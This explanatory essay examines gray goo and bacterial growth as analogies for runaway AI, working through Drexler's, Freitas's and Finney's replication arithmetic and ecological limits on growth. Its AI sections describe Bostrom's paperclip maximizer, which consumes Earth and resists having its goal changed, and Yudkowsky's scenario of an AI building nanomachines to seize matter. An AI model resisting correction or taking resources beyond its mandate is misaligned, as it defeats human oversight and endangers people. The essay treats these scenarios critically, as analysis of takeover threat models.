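# Gray goo and biological growth as analogies for runaway AI: what the comparison shows and where it fails

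## Where the comparison comes from and what it claims

Gray goo is a hypothetical disaster in which microscopic self-copying machines turn the Earth's living matter into more machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in 1986 as a danger of nanotechnology, which means building devices atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, prefer the name "global ecophagy", or roughly "eating the environment". Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the scenario, along with the growth of bacteria and weeds, to explain why a powerful AI might take more and more matter, energy and computing hardware even though nobody meant it to.

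### A machine that builds a copy of itself

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from materials around it, such as a bacterium or a computer worm. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a designed machine could also do this. He addressed the common-sense objection that a machine must be more complex than anything it builds, because it must contain a complete description of the product as well as the equipment to follow it. Against this, he pointed out that organisms reproduce with no loss of complexity.

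Von Neumann imagined three devices in a reservoir where machine parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it specifies. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. The controller has the constructor build the new machine, then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate inside the new machine, and releases it. If the description is of the three devices themselves, they produce another constructor, copier and controller with the same description inside, which can repeat the process.

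Von Neumann's design uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. The description covers only the three devices, and the copier duplicates the description itself. If the description had to include itself, it would also have to include a description of that description, and so on forever. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they copy and also use as instructions for building their other machinery.

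The description can also specify any extra device that plays no part in copying, and the machine then builds that device as well as more of itself. An error in that part of the description changes the device but does not affect the copying.

Von Neumann's design assumed ready-made parts. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, it also ignored fuel and energy and could not repair itself. He had shown that self-copying involves no logical contradiction, but building such a machine from raw matter and keeping it supplied is a separate problem.

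### Drexler's bottle

Drexler (1986) estimated the size and copying speed of a replicator in *Engines of Creation*. His replicator is a cell-sized factory with arms that place atoms according to instructions on a tape. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer, reached a total under 150 million, and then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. He also assumed that the machine could place a million atoms a second, a rate that fast enzymes nearly reach when they process molecules. At that rate, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

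Put one such machine in a bottle of suitable chemicals. If only the original could build, it would make 36 copies in ten hours, and a century's output would amount to what Drexler calls a respectable speck. But the copies build too. Their number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and ten hours has room for 36 doublings. The general formula is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting number, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time, the time a growing population takes to become twice as large. With one machine at the start, t = 36,000 seconds and T = 1,000 seconds, N is 2^36, or about 69 billion.

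Drexler went on to say that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, more than the Earth in less than two, and more than the Sun and planets together four hours after that. His arithmetic is correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so after ten hours the swarm would be a grain of dust in the bottle, weighing little more than a milligram. It would weigh a ton after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38, so almost all of the growth comes at the end.

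The same sentence finishes with a condition, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". Freitas and Merkle, who reprint the passage in their survey of replicator designs, end the quotation at the ton and omit this condition. It matters as much as the doubling, because the formula holds only while every replicator finds feedstock (the material and energy it needs to make a copy) as quickly as the first one did. A bottle with one kilogram of usable chemicals would be empty after about 55 doublings, a little over 15 hours. A bottle twice as large would last another 1,000 seconds.

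Drexler acknowledged that replicators multiply exponentially unless something such as lack of room or resources restrains them, and later in the book he called unlimited exponential growth a fantasy even in space. If a civilization spreads outward at a steady speed, the resources it can reach grow with the cube of the time elapsed, so exponential growth would eventually outpace them.

### What "gray goo" meant

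Seven chapters after the bottle example, Drexler imagined replicators loose in the world. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". But the 1,000-second doubling time is for the replicator in the bottle, which lives on prepared chemicals. Gray goo would have to find its raw materials in leaves, soil and flesh, and break them down before it could use them. The arithmetic doesn't show that it could do this and still double every 1,000 seconds.

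The goo need not be gray or gooey. Drexler liked the name because it conveyed that replicators able to wipe out life could be dull, "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". They would be superior in the evolutionary sense that they outcompete everything else, but they would still have no value, and he saw no reason to admire them for their ability to spread.

Drexler himself extended the argument to AI a few paragraphs later. He wrote that advanced AI systems might gain enough knowledge and power to displace people and that, like goo, they would not need to be better than what they displaced at anything except competing. But he added that what AI systems did would depend "on their natures and their goals", a condition he had not attached to goo, which has no goals.

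### From goo to AI

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought gray goo to a wider readership in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share the dangerous ability to copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying was a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or a network. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world. He quoted Drexler's goo passage at length and added that a simple laboratory accident could cause such an end.

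Joy thought that computing power might permit an intelligent robot by 2030, and that from there it was a small step to a robot species making evolved copies of itself. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford these resources. Joy's reasoning therefore applies only to AI systems that multiply.

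The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar outcome in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), reasoning from the machine's goals. He argued that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would pursue whatever top goal its designers had given it. That goal could be serving humanity, or something completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team of programmers installing such a goal by mistake. The machine then converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories and resists any attempt to give it a different goal.

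According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips suit the thought experiment because nobody is likely to build a machine to maximize them, and because they carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war. The thought experiment shows that a highly intelligent system can have a pointless goal without contradiction. It gives no estimate of how often programmers would build such a system.

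Unlike goo, the maximizer is an optimizer, a system that picks actions according to how well they serve a goal. It would build more factories because factories yield paperclips, but it might never copy itself. Bostrom expected artificial minds to be easy to copy, at almost no cost once the hardware exists, but he also thought efficiency might favor putting all the computing power into one mind.

The best-known wording of the idea comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". The remark comes from a passage about nanotechnology, though people now quote it as a general truth about AI. In that passage, an AI works out how to design proteins, has the first crude molecular machines within about a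 week, and can then rearrange the matter of the solar system.

### Two uses of the comparison

Yudkowsky's scenario uses gray goo literally, with an AI building self-copying nanomachines as its tool. Bostrom's paper also uses the idea literally when it lists molecular manufacturing, citing Drexler's book, among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. In the analogy, the AI itself behaves like goo, without anyone building nanomachines. It takes whatever it can reach, possibly by ordinary means such as buying, persuading, hacking or building factories.

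Confusing the literal story with the analogy leads people to cite the wrong evidence. If chemistry rules out nanomachines that can live on leaves and soil, that version of the literal story fails, but an AI with conventional robots is no less worrying than before. Drexler later dismissed the goo scenario as "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, but he was writing about nanotechnology, so his change of emphasis does not affect the analogy. An experiment in which an AI model takes more computing power than its task requires would support the analogy a little, but it would not help show whether nanomachines can work.

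Some writers on catastrophic risk treat gray goo and runaway AI as separate dangers. The physicist Frank Wilczek, in another chapter of the collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, named two technologies as especially likely to run away: capable robots whose goals people specify ever more broadly and abstractly, and self-reproducing machines, including artificial organisms. Wilczek thought that the various runaway technologies had little in common and that each deserved separate attention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent paper from the research group Forethought, also lists AI takeover and nanotechnology as separate challenges. Wilczek's warning is fair, and anyone who reasons from goo to AI has to show exactly what the two share.

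### How to test an analogy

The argument from analogy is that goo has a certain feature and leads to a certain result, so AI, which shares the feature, will lead to the same result. This inference works only if the shared feature produces the result. For example, goo and volcanic ash may both consist of fine gray particles, but that similarity doesn't show whether ash can multiply.

Von Neumann applied this kind of check to his own comparison between a gene and the description inside his machine. Copying the description is the basic act of reproduction, and random changes to it act like mutations, which are mostly fatal but occasionally allow further copying. These parallels hold because they depend only on the machine copying the description and following it. But he noted that a natural gene probably holds general cues rather than a complete description of the organism, so it would be a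 mistake to conclude from the machine that genes are full blueprints.

If the replicator in Drexler's bottle had the same size, speed and chemicals, but its copies could not copy themselves, ten hours would yield 36 new machines instead of 69 billion. The growth is explosive because each new machine can make more machines, not because the machines are small. An AI could share this pattern of growth only if its output also added to its capacity to produce more.

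Paperclips do not copy themselves, so a maximizer running a single factory at full capacity would produce them at a constant rate. To grow exponentially, it would first have to turn its output into more factories or more capable versions of itself. That is possible in principle. Von Neumann's machine with the extra device makes another product along with a copy of itself, and Drexler noted that a ton of replicators, once reprogrammed, could make a ton of some other product as fast as they had copied themselves. But a loop in which output builds more capacity is an additional assumption about mines, power stations and chip plants, and Bostrom's paperclip story does not include one.

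The comparison with living things needs the same care. Bostrom warned against assuming that artificial minds would behave like those of humans or other animals. A bacterium takes up food and divides as fast as it does because its ancestors outbred their rivals. A designed program need not have such ancestors, and if it consumes in the same way without them, something else must be the cause. The obvious candidate is its goal.

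### The four claims

The comparison contains four claims. A person can accept one and reject the next, but the full alarm about gray goo depends on all four.

1. **Such a consumer is possible.** Drexler argued that living cells prove the possibility of self-copying molecular machinery as birds prove the possibility of flight. His own book shows how far that takes him. Leonardo da Vinci had birds to go by, and his flying machines could never have worked as he drew them. With AI, copying the software is the easy part. The harder question is whether a system could get hold of hardware, energy and materials while people tried to prevent it.

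2. **It could grow very fast.** Speed depends on the doubling time and on the supply of feedstock. Drexler derived his 1,000 seconds from a count of atoms and an assumed working rate, for a machine bathed in prepared chemicals. An AI that copies its software onto existing computers has a doubling time of its own, and so does one that must build new computers or new factories. None of them can simply take over Drexler's.

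3. **It needs no malice to do harm.** In an interview with Casey Walker, Joy said that disaster could follow from good or bad intent, and that it could start with a nation, a company, one person or an accident. Smallpox, which Wilczek cites, devastated the peoples of the New World, and a virus intends nothing. This is the best supported of the four claims and also the one that proves least. It takes away a reason for comfort without giving a reason to expect harm.

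4. **It would not stop by itself.** Goo would halt when it ran out of something or when something else stopped it; Joy told Walker that such a creation spreads until it reaches some sort of limit. With an optimizer the answer turns on the goal. "As many paperclips as possible" is an unbounded goal, one for which more is always better and no amount counts as enough. Bostrom wrote that property into his example, so the example cannot show that the AI systems people actually build will have it.

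## How far a self-copying machine could get

Drexler's replicators stop when they use up the raw material in their bottle. Outside it, they would have all the life on the Earth's surface to consume. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas tried to work out how long that supply would last. He first assumed that nothing limited the replicators, then added the obstacles.

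### With nothing in the way

Freitas's machine has about 70 million atoms and weighs about as much as the smallest cell that could live on its own. Its two arms each make a million placements a second, and he estimated that it would need at least 100 seconds to build a copy of itself. That is about ten times as fast as the fastest bacteria. The machine can also digest any living thing, while those bacteria can digest only certain foods.

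Gray goo eats living things because they supply both carbon and energy. The designs Freitas considered consist largely of diamond-like carbon, and carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Rock also holds little usable energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic meter of rock gives off less than a millionth of a watt, while nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic meter of machinery. Sunlight is a better source, but the plants on an average square meter of land contain about ten times as much chemical energy as eight hours of strong sunshine delivers to that area.

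Freitas put the world's biomass at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If the machines could use every atom of carbon in it, they would end up weighing about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and everything else would be sludge. The time this takes follows from

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms), M is the mass of all the machines after time t, and τ is the replication time. The mass has to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76. Conversion therefore takes 76 replication times, which is 7,600 seconds or a little over two hours.

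The formula has e where Drexler's doubling had 2 because Freitas assumes that each part of an unfinished copy starts work as soon as it is in place, which few designs could manage. If each copy must be complete before it starts work, the swarm needs 109 doublings, which take about three hours. Freitas also tried a replication time of one second, which gives 76 seconds for the whole biosphere. But arms moving that fast would run hot and make more errors, and he called the figure probably unachievable.

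### Distance, sulfur and regrowth

No population can spread faster than its members travel. Freitas assumed that the machines drift on the wind at 10 meters a second. From a single release site, they would take three to four weeks to reach the far side of the globe, about 20,000 kilometers away. With more sites, evenly spaced, the time is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so a hundred sites cut it to about three days and a million to about 40 minutes.

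Freitas concluded that enough release sites would overcome this limit, and he pictured aircraft scattering the machines. A laboratory accident would have only one release site, so the machines would have to spread from there, and the world would have weeks to respond. It would have very little time if somebody released them from a fleet of aircraft.

The machines also need elements other than carbon. Their growth depends on the limiting resource, the input in shortest supply relative to need, which for the published designs is sulfur. The designs are 3.65% to 7.98% sulfur by weight, while the human body, which Freitas used to represent living matter, is about 0.2%. So a machine has to process 19 to 41 times as much material as it would if its food matched its own composition, and Freitas lengthened the replication time by the same factor. At the upper end, the replication time rises from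 100 seconds to about 68 minutes, and the time to consume the whole biosphere rises from two hours to three and a half days.

Sulfur would limit the total as well as the speed. The biomass Freitas considers contains only enough sulfur for machines weighing about a tenth to a quarter of what its carbon would allow. The machines could get more sulfur from soil and rock, though this would take extra digging and hauling, or a designer could choose a composition with less sulfur. So scarcity limits these designs much more than it limits replicators in general.

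Very slow goo would also have to outpace plant regrowth. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year. The range is wide because nobody knows how strongly forests and oceans would respond.

### Waste heat

Building things takes energy, and most of that energy ends up as heat. The heat from a few self-copying machines would be negligible, but if they covered the planet, it would limit their growth, because the Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. This cap on growth is the waste-heat limit.

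Freitas considered the last doubling, when half the final population of machines builds the other half. The shortest time it can take is

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

where E is the heat that the last doubling gives off, in joules, and T is the highest average surface temperature allowed, in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the heat that an Earth at temperature T radiates, in watts. It rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so a hotter planet sheds heat much faster. The second term is the sunlight that the Earth has to get rid of anyway. What remains is the machines' allowance.

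With no machines, the two terms balance at 281 K, or about 8°C. The real average is several degrees higher because the equation leaves out greenhouse gases. Freitas chose a warming of about 4°C, to 285 K, because he thought climate scientists would notice it immediately. At that temperature the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts, which leaves 10¹⁶ watts for the machines. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that ordinary, inefficient methods would give off 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram built. On his figures, the last doubling then takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

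If the machines are allowed to warm the Earth to 300 K (27°C), they can use about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, that is enough to build about 520 million kilograms of machines a second over the whole planet. A population with a 100-second replication time reaches that rate when it weighs about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of Freitas's figure for biomass. One machine could multiply to that mass in less than two hours, ignoring the distance the machines would have to spread.

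After that, growth is no longer exponential. Together the machines can add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A faster machine only reaches the ceiling sooner. This condition concerns what comes out of a replicator, unlike Drexler's condition about the bottle of chemicals, which concerned what goes in. Freitas and Merkle later listed both among the requirements for continued exponential growth, along with room to spread and freedom from predators and early breakdown.

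### Checking the heat calculation

The 20-month figure is wrong because it overstates the heat released by the last doubling. To get 20 months from the equation, that doubling must release 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of biomass on Earth. But Drexler's estimate is 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished product. By Freitas's own account, only 23% of the biomass can become machines, and half of those machines exist before the last doubling starts. The doubling therefore builds about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of machines and releases about 5.8 × 10²² joules, nearly nine times less than the 20-month figure requires.

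His count of doublings suggests the same mistake. He wrote that about 17 remain when the machines weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, but 17 doublings would bring them to the mass of the entire biosphere, more than four times the mass that could be built from its carbon.

Freitas estimated in his paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, but his table attributes five times as much heat to the last doubling alone. The machines would also give off heat when they digested material they couldn't use, but this can't explain the difference, because food cannot give off more heat than it contains. Solar power wouldn't explain it either, since most of the sunlight the machines captured would have warmed the ground anyway.

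Freitas also made an error in the other direction by presenting 20 months as the time for the whole conversion, when it covers only the last doubling. His own rule is that the heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as its last doubling, which would make it more than three years.

Freitas's biomass figure, 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, is out of date. The standard modern estimate, which Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published in 2018, is about half that, 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. With less carbon available, the machines could make fewer copies and would give off less heat in total.

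The table gives the length of the whole heat-limited phase at 100 megajoules per kilogram.

| Basis of the calculation | 285 K (4°C of warming) | 300 K | 373 K (water boils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's heat figures | 38 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Heat from building the machines only | 4.4 months | 25 days | 3.6 days |
| The same, with half the biomass | 2.1 months | 12 days | 1.7 days |

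The point at which heat starts to limit growth barely changes, because it depends on how fast the machines build, not on how much biomass is left to consume. With the modern figure, it comes at 0.002% of biomass instead of 0.001%. This preserves the central result that heat would end exponential growth while the machines were still a tiny fraction of the living world. But the warning time for the same temperature rise falls from Freitas's estimate of more than a year and a half to two to four months.

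These times are still rough, because the equation assumes that the planet warms and sheds heat as one body, without delay. If the heat reached the oceans, they could absorb 10²³ joules and warm by only about 0.01°C. But Freitas pointed out that the machines would be sitting on leaves, under a thin layer of still air that conducts heat badly. If all the heat stayed in the machines and their food, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000°C. How fast goo could work depends on how well wind carries the heat away, a question Freitas left open.

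### Warning and defense

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every kind of goo he examined in time for an effective defense. Within days, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney replied in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but disputed the conclusions he drew from them.

Finney called the 20-month case absurd. It applies only if the machines limit warming to 4°C to avoid detection, but people would notice New York disappearing even if they weren't measuring the temperature. Machines without that limit could run hotter. The biomass they consume sets the physical limit, since living things boil at 373 K and wood catches fire at around 500 K. At the boiling point, the corrected heat-limited phase takes days.

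He also objected to the 100 megajoules. That figure makes nanomachines less efficient than plants, which by Freitas's own estimate give off only 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. Finney tried 10, which cuts Freitas's seven months at 300 K to about three weeks, or to between one and three days with the corrections above. Freitas had argued, reasonably, that early machines would be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of living matter, but his argument doesn't cover later machines.

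Finney overstated the speed when he wrote that with Drexler's best figure it would all be over in minutes. He took this from the 76-second case, which assumes a machine that copies itself in one second, and Freitas had dismissed such a machine. A machine that takes 100 seconds to copy itself would need about two hours, however little heat it gave off, and weeks to cross the globe from a single release site. If the machines give off little enough heat, distance limits an accidental release more than heat does.

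Finney's best objection was that defenders might detect goo without being able to stop it. Freitas expected defenders to have the advantage because they could stockpile machines beforehand, would not need to spend effort on copying, and could wreck a machine more easily than an attacker could build one. One surveillance system he described uses 10²¹ microscopic monitors to visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that this would be among the most sophisticated imaginable uses of nanotechnology, yet Freitas had set it against goo that couldn't match a green plant. Finney wrote that goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built such a system.

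Freitas's heat calculation does not cover his hardest case, airborne replicators made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON). These would take all four elements from the air and run on sunlight. If they replicated every 2,750 seconds, they would dim the Sun by 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely after two days, leaving about three and a half hours between the first clear sign and darkness. They would then shade one another, and their growth would slow to a constant rate. As a remedy, Freitas proposed surrounding the whole planet with a net of extremely fine mesh, which defensive machines would pull down through the atmosphere. "We better hope that it's not possible to build CHON replicators," Finney wrote in a follow-up message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000).

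Freitas's estimate of darkness in two days is less alarming than it looks. He calculated it from a single machine but ignored the time its descendants would take to spread. The wind would need weeks to carry them around the world, so darkness in two days would again require somebody to release machines in many places. Freitas also thought that a machine made of only these four elements would be very difficult to build.

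### Could anyone build one?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon), argued that the machine assumed so far is impossible. His argument appeared in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, which also ran Drexler's forecast of a manufacturing revolution, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). Smalley wrote that to control a reaction, a machine would need fingers to hold all the atoms around the reaction site. He argued that so many fingers would not fit, because they are made of atoms too, and that the atoms they held would stick to them and not come off.

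Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, where it would react. Enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together in the right positions without gripping each atom. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water.

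Smalley's first argument was against a design Drexler had not proposed. His second is more serious, particularly for goo, which has to work outdoors. Later chemical objections develop it into a dilemma about conditions inside the machine.

A self-copying machine that works in water needs catalysts that can pick out one kind of molecule among thousands, and such catalysts work by changing shape. Anything flexible enough to do that shakes constantly at room temperature, so mounting it on a rigid arm would not make it more precise. The machine also needs energy carriers and building blocks, which require more enzymes. With all these parts, it would be a cell, and its arms would be redundant. Any metal parts would corrode or oxidize, and a machine containing much metal would have trouble finding enough of it to copy itself.

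If the machine is dry instead, its parts tend to clump, because surfaces at this scale attract each other strongly when there is no liquid between them. The machine also has to maintain a vacuum while it takes in raw material and expels waste, and every opening leaks. Building diamond requires molecular fragments so reactive that they would attack almost anything else in the machine. There is also no known way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so it is hard to see how a machine with a sealed diamond shell would open to release its copy.

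Defenders of nanotechnology have several answers. Chemists have simulated tools that place carbon on diamond and look nothing like enzymes. Critics also tend to hold one part of the design fixed and then show that another part fails, whereas an engineer would change several together. For example, if fuel molecules cannot cross a wall without letting in gas, electricity or moving rods could carry power through it instead. A dangerous system could also use living cells to eat and multiply, and dry machinery for whatever cells do badly. Defenders concede a lot with this last answer, though, because if the part that eats the biosphere is a modified microbe, the threat is green goo, the version of the scenario with altered or designed organisms, and it has the limits of living things.

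These problems are much worse for a machine that forages in soil than for one that receives purified chemicals in a clean chamber, though they do not prove that goo is impossible. Laboratory work has so far taken the clean-chamber approach.

### Eighteen atoms

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., December 2025) introduced the method behind the most direct tests so far of Drexler's idea. Barrera and Thanabalasingam work at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, and their coauthors include Freitas and Merkle.

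The setup inverts the usual scanning tunneling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. A flat silicon chip, the workpiece, hangs above a surface dotted with tall molecules that serve as tools. Each tool stands on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The operators first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to expose a reactive spot, then use a voltage to knock off the tool's cap. They lower the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they draw the chip back, the carbon pair breaks away from the tool and stays on the chip.

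In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed single pairs of carbon atoms correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They also added second pairs on top of the first to make chains of four carbon atoms. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, also covers removing atoms. Their first tool was unreliable on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. A version with shorter legs and one germanium atom replaced by carbon removed silicon in all 163 of its trials. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, drawing an L.

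These results counter Smalley's objection about fingers by showing that a tool can carry a fragment to a chosen spot, bond it there and let go, with no other tool holding the neighboring atoms. They do not address the second half of the argument, because the experiments took place in an ultra-high vacuum, at 4 K in Cowie's and at 4 K or 77 K in Blue's. The tools were ready-made molecules from a chemistry laboratory, and the operators moved to a fresh one after each transfer.

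The X is still very far from a replicator. It has 18 atoms, while Freitas's machine has 70 million. At a 93% success rate per step, 100 placements would all succeed about once in a thousand tries, so building anything large requires a way to find and repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues showed a first example of such a repair when they removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a review by Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), describes scaling up as a huge barrier because every added step could fail.

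Automation may help with the labor. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials. But the system operates a microscope that still cannot copy itself. Shvydun and colleagues also describe a route that avoids moving atoms one at a time. Chemists design strands of DNA that fold themselves into boxes, gears and rotors, and a single small batch yields about 10¹² copies. These structures do not copy themselves either, and chemists have to supply the strands.

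### Factories that stay put

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that useful nanotechnology needed free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explained why in their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They proposed instead a stationary factory with rows of simple robot arms. Drexler had sketched one in 1992. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the machine takes in a solution of small organic molecules, passes them through ten stages of progressively larger assemblers, and makes a product of about a kilogram in about an hour.

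Such a factory could make parts for another factory, but it could not replicate out of control. The press release for the paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), says an arm removed from the factory would stop working, like a light bulb removed from its socket. The factory itself would stop without deliveries of purified chemicals. A runaway replicator would have to carry its own complete instructions, contain all its own manufacturing equipment, turn raw living matter into parts, and move around. A manufacturer would have to pay for each of these abilities and gain nothing from them. Phoenix concluded that runaway replication could come only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident".

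This contradicts Joy's fear of a laboratory accident that ends the world. Freitas doubted such accidents in 2000, writing that machines able to eat the whole biosphere would need long and purposeful development, or deliberate experiments in artificial life. But the argument from incentives does not cover somebody who wants a weapon. Freitas had considered an attacker whose machines multiply quietly until there are enough of them, then stop copying and start destroying. A well-designed factory would not prevent that.

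Drexler wrote in Times Higher Education that physical law does not forbid gray goo, and that he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. He regretted the catchy name, and wrote that the scenario would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". Instead, swarms of tiny robots came to dominate the public's idea of nanotechnology. Researchers in unrelated fields that had adopted the term tried to distance themselves from goo, which led to false claims that the underlying ideas were scientifically impossible.

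The case for factories rests on engineering and cost, so it holds whatever Drexler's motives were. He did have an interest in rescuing his field's reputation, and Finney had suspected as early as 2000 that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, was playing down goo for political reasons. Drexler complained that goo had drawn attention away from dangers that need no replicators. Phoenix worried most that a factory able to make almost anything cheaply could also make powerful weapons in unprecedented quantities, and that countries might start an arms race to have them first.

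## What living things do with spare resources

Bacteria already find raw material in soil, water and flesh, break it down and build copies of themselves, as gray goo would have to do. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can double every 20 minutes when it has plenty of food. One cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If a single cell and all its descendants kept up that pace, they would weigh as much as the Earth after 132 doublings, or 44 hours.

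Bacteria have had more than three billion years to multiply. Freitas cites an estimate of 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth, a number that one cell's descendants could reach in 34 hours of unchecked growth. Since the total does not keep doubling, on average only about one of the two cells from each division can live to divide again. The other starves, or something eats it, or a virus kills it.

### Crowding, iron and viruses

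The simplest model of crowding is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of organisms, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. The growth rate r is what each organism would add to the population per unit of time without competition. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain.

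While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and the population grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/r. As N rises, the bracket shrinks. Growth stops at K, and above K the population declines. In a flask with room for a billion *E. coli*, one cell's descendants would reach half of capacity in about ten hours and 99% a little over two hours later.

The equation describes the slowdown without explaining it, because K stands for everything that holds the population back. It also assumes that crowding takes effect at once, so a population that starts below K can never overshoot it, although real populations can.

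The limiting resource, which was sulfur for Freitas's machines, helps set K. The nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig popularized the idea that when one nutrient limits a crop, adding others does not raise its yield. For the phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae and bacteria) in large parts of the open ocean, the limiting resource is iron. In 1995 Kenneth Coale and other oceanographers spread dissolved iron over a patch of the equatorial Pacific. A massive bloom followed, using nitrate and sunlight that phytoplankton there normally leave unused because they lack iron.

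Viruses and predators remove much of what does grow. Bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, are the most common cause of bacterial death, according to Cooper and Sweere (2026) in *Microbial Primer*. The marine virologist Curtis Suttle estimated in 2007 that viruses kill about 20% of the ocean's microbial mass every day. A population could replace that loss by doubling once every three days. The same loss would make almost no difference to *E. coli* in rich food, where it doubles 72 times a day.

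If viruses killed only a fifth of the bacteria each day, they could not hold back bacteria growing at full speed. Scarce food first slows growth to a pace that viruses and predators can match. Viruses and predators also kill more of a species as it starts to take over. A virus, for example, drifts until it bumps into a suitable host, so it finds one sooner when that host is common.

### Lotka's principle

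These checks explain why growth stops, but they don't show that life tends toward restraint. Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical ecology, argued for the opposite tendency. Garrison, Morton and Norman write in their entry *LOTKA, Alfred James* that his 1925 book gave Verhulst's equation its "first great exposition".

Lotka's *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) starts from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that organisms compete above all for available energy, the part of energy that can do work. An organism that captures more of it, and spends it on survival and reproduction, will leave more descendants. Often the extra energy is taken from rivals, which leaves the total unchanged. But if a source is untapped, an organism that can use it will spread without displacing others, and the total flow of energy through living things will increase.

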